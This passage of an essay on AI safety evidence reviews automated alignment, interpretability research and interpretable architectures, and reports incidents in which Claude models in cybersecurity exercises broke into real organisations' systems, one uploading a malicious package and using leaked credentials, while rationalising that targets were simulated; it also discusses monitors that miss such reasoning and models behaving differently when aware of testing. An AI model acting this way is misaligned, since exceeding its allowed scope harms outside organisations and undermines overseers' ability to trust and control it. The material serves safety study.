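In a smaller experiment, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. However, the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was working to reduce, so the comparison leaves out anything else the full training achieves.

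The study's main limit is that benchmarks are only a proxy for how models behave in use. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, and agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies report their own alignment scores, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. The tests that Chen and colleagues withheld from their agents reduce this worry for their small models but don't remove it.

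A method that works on measurable failures may also make people too confident about failures that can't be measured. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automating alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is deliberately sabotaging the research. The danger is greatest on tasks where people have to judge whether a result is right and their judgement is flawed. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such tasks, so their success is little evidence of how agents would do on them.

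### Failures that the tests missed

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. All four happened during exercises that required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models.

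In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment. The case that worried its researchers most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An unreleased research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

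Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers' experiments on the record of the Mythos 5 incident later led it to conclude that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted what it saw as a sign of the real internet after only about 1 percent of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

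The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might up to about 88 percent of the time soon after it committed to the upload, but close to zero percent of the time by the point at which it published the package.

Next they edited the record and let the model continue from there. Adding signs at one point in the record that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on acting outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) stayed at about 45 percent. Only a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

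A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. The researchers suspect that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum, which may also have biased how it interpreted new evidence.

Carlsmith hopes to see this sort of behavioural experiment on a much larger scale. The experiment supported a more specific diagnosis than "the model was mistaken". Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

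The researchers could not determine whether Mythos 5's statements about a simulation were sincere. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest reports, but the researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. They also could not find a single root cause in its training.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before, but its audits before release did not show how severe they were. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. In a later search of about 481 million transcripts, it found no other incident as serious as the four. The search reveals little about how often models fail in similar situations, because few of those transcripts would have involved one. When the researchers rebuilt the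 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the behaviour.

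Later models behave better in tests. In the rebuilt exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, and Anthropic reports fewer sandbox escapes by the newer Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or through awareness that they were being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But in its rebuilt exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

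Anthropic also checked whether its other defences would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught them, and the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. The monitor would have repeated the model's mistake, so their failures would not have been independent.

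### What interpretability has added

After-the-fact interpretability might show whether a model's statements match what goes on inside it. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He had some early grounds for optimism. One team at Anthropic had deliberately given a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

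Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that interpretability tools make errors and that researchers have no independent record of a network's "real" thoughts to check them against. He added that finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none, because the sign may be in activity the tools fail to capture. He did not think black-box testing would do better, since a sufficiently capable system could evade it. He recommended using both as layers of defence because no single method is guaranteed to work.

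Earlier that year, his team had reported a disappointing result with sparse autoencoders, the tools that researchers use to split a network's activity into features. The autoencoders were worse than a much simpler classifier at detecting harmful requests. In December 2025 the team announced a turn to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now pick a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and judge a method by whether it measurably helps, rather than aiming mainly to reconstruct how a whole network operates.

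The pragmatic turn is probably a better use of researchers' time, but it supports a weaker kind of assurance. A classifier can be very good at flagging a known danger without giving any reason to think the network contains no others. Interpretability alone is therefore less likely to fill the gap that black-box testing leaves.

The Mythos 5 investigation tested newer tools on a failure that nobody had planted. The natural language autoencoder turns a snapshot of the network's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. The template lens measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Together they gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can produce false details and that the template lens scores only single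 words, so its researchers treated a finding as meaningful when both tools pointed to similar concepts. Overall, the researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which they have more experience interpreting, even though models do not always write down what drives their behavior.

Interpretability provided supporting evidence about an incident that had already happened. One investigation isn't enough to judge how useful the tools are, but with 2027 a month away, this is still far from reliably detecting most problems.

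### An assurance that rests on limited ability

Anthropic nevertheless judged in August 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with a chain of claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims are that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

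METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says the review's conclusions did not change before publication.

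A model's limited ability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts, because it holds whatever the model's motives are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The total risk is one in ten thousand. If its successor is just as likely to be misaligned but would succeed one time in ten, the risk rises to one in a hundred, even though the models' motives and what developers know about them haven't changed. Any argument from inability weakens in this way as models become more capable.

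To keep using the argument, developers also have to know the limits of a model's abilities, and these are getting harder to establish. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best tests for automated research had also reached their ceiling. By November METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

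Even when developers define warning signs in advance, it can be hard to tell whether a model shows them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of mid-July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's ratings have begun to reflect these changes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that in October 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". By August 2026 its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low", one step up from "very low" in the previous report. As the case for low risk relies less on models being unable to cause harm, it has to rely more on evidence about their motives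 and about safeguards, and METR found both kinds of evidence weak.

This is the best current support for the strong form of the first premise, that all empirical work together cannot justify enough confidence in opaque AI. It shows that the evidence about motives and safeguards fell short for one developer's models in 2026. It does not show that such evidence must always fall short, and the experiments on Mythos 5 give some reason to think researchers can learn more than they now know.

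### What a new architecture would still need

Most of this work measures behaviour, so much of it would also apply to a system with readable parts. A benchmark for sycophancy, for example, needs only questions and the model's answers. A model with a concept bottleneck could contain a unit for the user's opinion and give it too much weight. A person could see the weight and perhaps correct it, but they would first have to know that flattering the user is a common failure, and then need a test to tell how much weight is too much.

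Researchers also need to distinguish failures that call for different defences. In a June progress report, METR (2026) charts incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. On this chart, an agent that openly breaks its limits would be far from one that hides a small violation. The first might call for a stronger barrier, and the second for a better way to check the agent's reports.

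People who write specifications depend on the same knowledge. Before these incidents, a careful engineer might have required that a model attack only simulated targets, and assumed that it could tell which targets were simulated. The Mythos 5 record shows that a model can have the evidence it needs and still misread it. A proof that assumes the model can tell the difference could be logically valid and still give no protection. A readable world model would not help either if it described the network as closed when someone had left it open.

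Some of the empirical findings would not apply to a transparent-by-design system. The failure rates were measured on particular models, and a training method that reduces deception in a conventional network might have no effect in a different one, so developers would have to measure again. They would also need records of the new system in use. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed those runs, and the fourth incident among them, only while gathering transcripts for METR.

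## Language models built with few connections

One way to make a neural network easier to read is to remove most of its connections, so that a person can follow the few that remain. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers released small language models with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced some of these models' circuits down to single weights, but concluded that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way.

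### Why ordinary networks are tangled

Each neuron in a conventional dense network connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). To find out why a neuron responded, a person therefore has to trace thousands of weights back to other neurons, most of which respond to a mixture of concepts.

Superposition, the leading explanation for this mixing, relies on nearly perpendicular directions, which can far outnumber the dimensions of a space. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) use a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes to produce more than a million such directions in 1,024 dimensions. No two overlap by more than about 0.06, on a scale where perpendicular directions score 0 and identical ones score 1. A network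 could store a concept along each direction with little interference if only a few were active at once.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured the mixing directly. They trained a small language model whose neurons mostly respond to one recognisable thing each, then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 of the original neurons. In an ordinary model nobody knows what is being combined, so researchers cannot test their theories of superposition as directly.

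The OpenAI team started from the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger network in which concepts are separate and connections are few. If that is right, developers could try to train the larger, sparser network directly. But ordinary neurons may be somewhat more readable than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders find. Each of those neurons still has thousands of connections, however.

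### Forcing most weights to zero

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token in the text. Attention layers move information between tokens, while layers of ordinary neurons work on each token separately. Both read from the channels and add their results back.

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. Their main change to standard training was to set all but the largest weights in each layer's matrices to zero after every step. The network starts dense, and the share of zeros grows over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading one concept over many neurons would take more connections than the network has.

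The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the circuit behind each one. Their pruning program gives every node (a neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch. It adjusts the switches to make this sum as small as possible:

task error + λ × number of nodes left on

Here λ sets how heavily the program penalises size. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the particular input. The target average error is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

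Two tests support the result. The model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, but does it very badly when only the circuit is frozen. The second test is more informative because the program selected the circuit for its ability to pass the first.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for matching these marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

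1. At the opening mark, the first layer of neurons produces two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later in the network, an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) has to find the opening mark from the end of the string. It multiplies a query q from the last token by a key kᵢ from each token i. The quote detector supplies the keys, so the product is large only at the opening mark.
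3. The head copies a value vᵢ from each token, weighted by how well its key matched. The quote type classifier supplies the values. The output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = e^(qkᵢ) / (e^(qk₁) + … + e^(qkₙ))

4. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative one a closing single mark.

Suppose q is 8 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets over 99 percent of the attention weight, so the output is almost exactly the value stored there.

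The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. The researchers are optimistic that, with so few connections, someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also checked what the nodes do across all the training text and found that some, but not all, keep a single meaning.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. This is a flawed way to count because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over a hundred. The researchers predicted that the model would close very long nested lists wrongly, and the complete, unpruned model did. They also made it fail by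 putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists as well. Reading the circuit let the researchers predict where the model would fail before they had seen it fail, which they could not have done from a record of passed tests.

The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without data from the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they picked because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

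### How the circuits and the costs grow

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections could be arranged in more ways.

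But the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The tasks were also much simpler than the behaviors people want to understand in frontier models. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post about the paper (2025), asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

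The most serious obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for a model that costs $100 million to train, the sparse version would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, also from the team, calls this "a terrible cost".

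Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they have specialised circuits for multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. When the few nonzero weights are scattered through a table, the chip either multiplies zeros needlessly or has to use its slower general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the general-purpose circuits perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with nearly 1,000 trillion for the specialised ones. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement but argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because wiring any input to any output takes up space. They describe their models as "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

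They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates one model's activity into the other's. Then they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and used the bridge to add the change that would switch the sparse model's quote signal from double to single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

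These experiments are preliminary and used a dense model with only four layers. Even with a bridged model, the deployed system would still be the opaque one, and the sparse model would be a tool for interpreting it after the fact. The researchers suggest training this tool on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. That would strengthen empirical safety work without replacing it.

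### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit that performs a task is a faithful explanation only if the full model performs the task in the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But four tests suggested that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use.

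Drori tested pruning on an absurd task: after a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes, but a method that only uncovered what the model does should not have found such a small circuit for the absurd one.

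Two further tests compared the same parts before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head concentrated on the person's name. In the pruned model, it spread its attention evenly over every token but still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Some nodes changed their meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one.

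The last test used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these properly, by matching the pronoun to the first name, or with a shortcut, by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of those cases right, so it was not relying on the shortcut. But in many of the 77 successful pruning runs, the circuit got almost all of those cases wrong. Someone who read such a circuit would expect a failure that the model doesn't have. It would be worse for safety if the circuit hid a failure that the model does have, and the method doesn't rule that out.

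Drori says these results show that the pruning method is flawed but are little evidence about sparse training itself. An important difference from OpenAI's method is that he set removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that freezing them at their averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes.

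One commenter, who referred to "our experiments", replied that zeroing had generally given larger circuits there, but called the evidence about changed nodes "very crisp". Another suggested that the whole problem arises because a program that can remove many nodes at once can choose removals whose side effects cancel out to give the right answer. This commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the most damaging choice. *Interpreting language model parameters*, a 2026 project on a small dense model, found that this kind of adversarial test seemed important for identifying which parts mattered.

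Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits were not fully faithful. Under a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, the result must stay the same when researchers swap any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing, and when they replace an irrelevant node's value with one from any other text. The circuits met the first condition only for some tasks, and Gao and colleagues froze nodes at an average, which is a weaker test than the second condition. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because researchers used it to predict errors that the full model then made. The 16-fold difference in size depends on pruning, so it is provisional until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method.

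Whether two models are found to share a circuit can depend on small choices in the analysis. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The connections in the dense model's circuits overlapped little with those in the sparse model's, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The attention heads seemed to overlap a great deal when the program broke ties between equally scored heads in a fixed order, but the overlap fell sharply when it broke them at random.

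### Explaining weights one at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one nonzero weight at a time instead of choosing a task. They tested whether a short description could predict when each weight matters across text like the model's training data.

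They removed the weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write about 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. To score a candidate, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = (E_removed − E_restored) / (E_removed − E_intact)

Each E is the model's average prediction error. For a description to pass, restoring the weight only where the description applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25 percent. The description also had to apply to at most half of the text, because "always" would otherwise get a perfect score. One weight in OpenAI's model passed easily with the description "the current token is *import* or *from*".

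The strictest version of the test repeated the scoring on ten fresh samples of text. About 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model, 1.5 percent in Drori's dense model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model that researchers often study. Sparse training therefore made single weights easier to describe, and this evidence doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised.

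About 85 percent of the surviving weights in the best model still had no reliable description. The true share of describable weights may be higher, because the Python functions could use only nearby tokens and could not express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". The success rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

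### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

Developers can also keep most of the weights and limit how many parts of the network are active at once. The model that Korznikov and colleagues used to study superposition works this way. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can affect the result for any token. A separate language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which new texts would activate it. Its guesses were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with equal performance and 50 percent by chance. The researchers also examined 15 of the sparse model's own predictions and found that 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons. But the sparse model had only learned to continue short children's stories.

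The ParityTransformer, from Mack and colleagues, applies the idea to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each layer of neurons, it replaces the incoming activity with a combination of a few directions from a very long fixed list. Storing and loading such a list at every layer would normally take too much memory and time, so the model calculates each direction from its position in the list. The sign of each coordinate depends on whether certain binary digits of the position contain an even or odd number of ones, a property called parity that gives the design its name. Position 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate based on the first and last digits gets a plus sign (two ones) and a coordinate based on only the first digit gets a minus sign (a single one).

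ParityTransformers take much less compute to train than weight-sparse models. The larger ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens of training text to match a dense model trained on 3 billion, and took about 1.2 times as long per token, so its training used roughly eight times as much compute. Mack and colleagues put the general range at 8 to 14 times.

The neurons receive only the selected features, so a feature in the list is certain to be part of the model's own calculation, which is not guaranteed with sparse autoencoders. In three standard tests, researchers flipped the ParityTransformer's answers by editing fewer features than they needed to with autoencoders on a dense model. But its features were somewhat harder to describe in words, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

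The guarantee does not cover attention, which is a large gap. Attention layers read the channels directly, so information can travel between tokens without ever appearing among the readable features. When the researchers put the same bottleneck before attention, the model predicted text about as well, but the features became harder to interpret. The features also have no names, unlike the units of a concept bottleneck, so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

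One experiment came closer to a practical safety task. The researchers trained a model on text with a planted association between the words "deploy" and "confidential", then used the model's features to search for the documents that caused it. The search did better than random queries and about as well as a search using autoencoders, but most of the documents it returned were not among them.

### How much people can read, and at what price

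| | Weight-sparse transformers | ParityTransformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest scale with readable parts | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Computing compared with a dense model | 100 to 1,000 times, for training and use | 8 to 14 times, for training |
| What people can read | Circuits for simple coding tasks, and when some single weights matter | Which features enter each layer of neurons |
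| What stays unexplained | Most of the surviving weights, and all complex behaviour | Attention, and the meaning of any feature nobody has labelled |

These models partly support the second premise, that developers can build AI people can read. People can read some of their parts, and can sometimes use what they read to predict a mistake. But nobody has read a whole model, even a small one. Reading the parts also takes a good deal of empirical work, since researchers have to choose a task, switch parts off and check the explanation on new inputs. In practice, researchers are still interpreting a network after training, but one built to make that easier. The quotation-mark circuit comes closest to something a person could have found just by following the connections.

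The third premise is that such AI can be capable enough at a bearable cost. It fails for weight-sparse transformers, according to the researchers who built them, but remains open for the ParityTransformer. A wealthy developer might accept an eightfold cost for a real gain in safety, and the extra training text needed fell from 9.4 times for the smaller model to 6.7 times for the larger. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

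Training sparse models with less compute may not be enough to make capable models understandable. Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large, and people might need other AI systems to make sense of them. They add that capable models might do some things in ways that no simple description can capture.

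## Language models built around named concepts

Developers can list named concepts first and train a model to calculate with them, instead of working out afterwards what the model's features stand for. The clearest precedent for replacing opaque models this way comes from much simpler systems that predict a single outcome from a table of data.

### A short list of rules that matched a secret score

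In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail and parole, people should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

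Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It comes with a questionnaire of more than 130 questions, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues had a program search records from Florida for the best short list of rules. It found this one:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
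2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. If a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old who has two, the man can see that the mistake moved him from rule 4 to rule 3 and ask for a correction. Anyone can also object to rule 1, which predicts an arrest for a young man even if he has never committed an offence.

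For this task, a readable model could replace the black box and the explanations of it, but not testing. Nobody could have known from reading the four rules that they would do as well as COMPAS, and a court in another state would have to check them against its own records.

Rudin's claim about accuracy was mainly about structured data, where simple and complex methods often perform equally well. She suggested that many models usually fit such data about equally well, so a simple one is probably among them. In this kind of data, columns such as age and prior offences already mean something to people, and the answer is yes or no. Language offers neither advantage, because a word like "bank" means little without its context, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce about 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens. Before anyone can write readable rules for language, something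 has to turn the text into meaningful columns.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Concept bottlenecks, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, give this job to a neural network. With invented numbers, a system that rates arthritis from knee X-rays might work like this:

1. The network gives "bone spurs" a score of 0.9 and "narrowed joint" a score of 0.2.
2. A second function computes the severity from these scores alone, as 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4.
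3. A radiologist who sees no bone spurs changes the first score to 0, and the severity falls to 0.6.

Training such a system takes labels for the concepts as well as for the final answers. The training error combines how far the scores are from the concept labels with how far the final answer is from the correct one. The radiologist can see that the network scored bone spurs as present, but not which marks on the X-ray caused that mistake.

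The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021 as concept leakage. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.91 in younger patients and 0.93 in older ones. A radiologist would read both as "bone spurs present", but the second function could use the difference to factor the patient's age into the rating. Training encourages this whenever the extra information makes the final answer more accurate. Editing the score would still change the answer by exactly the expected amount, so a test that checked only the size of the change would miss the leak.

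Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the second function on the true concept labels, so it never learned to use the extra information. But the system then can't use anything that the listed concepts leave out. That may be acceptable for grading knee X-rays, but a language model's list would have to cover whatever people write about. Designers have therefore added unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss.

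### Steerling-8B and the path around its concepts

The largest language model of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The company Guide Labs announced it in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) and made its weights public. Guide Labs published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June, and an expanded version by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) followed in August. The company serves the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability is cheap and works. Nearly all the published evidence about Steerling-8B comes from the company's own staff.

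Most of the model is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. For each token, the last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which a standard model would use directly to choose a word. Steerling-8B first passes h through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the sum of the named concepts that are active. Each of 33,732 concepts has its own direction, which the model multiplies by a score between 0 and 1.
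- û is the same kind of sum for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms during training without labels.
- ε is the residual, meaning whatever is left over: ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output layer multiplies h̄ by a list of weights for each possible token, so every token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, discovered concepts and a residual. For example, if the word "risk" scores 10, named concepts such as "investing" might contribute 3, discovered concepts 6 and the residual 1. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active for any token, which is few enough to inspect.

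But substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h. The output layer receives the same numbers it would have received without a concept module, as the June report notes. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same thing in a step-by-step diagram, where the concept information is subtracted and then added back. The module therefore does not restrict what the finished model can pass to its output layer. If someone deleted a named concept and let the model recompute the residual, the residual would restore what they had deleted, so an edit to k̂ changes the output only if the residual stays fixed.

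To push information into the concepts, Guide Labs switched the residual off at random during training, so the model could not depend on it, and trained the discovered concepts to capture whatever the named ones missed. In the release post, the company reports that the concept module accounts for over 84 percent of the contributions to the output, and that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84 percent figure counts named and discovered concepts together, so it could be just as high if the named ones contributed little. Three quarters of the concepts are discovered, and people can name those only after training, as with the features of any other network.

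A model trained without a residual does much worse. In a comparison of models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the one without a residual scored about 31 percent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 36 percent for the same design with a residual. Guessing gives 25 percent, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's lead over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual for this reason.

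This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a module with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts, and reported only a small loss of performance. The stricter design would be more useful for safety, but the later experiment suggests that the loss of performance is not small.

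### Where the names come from

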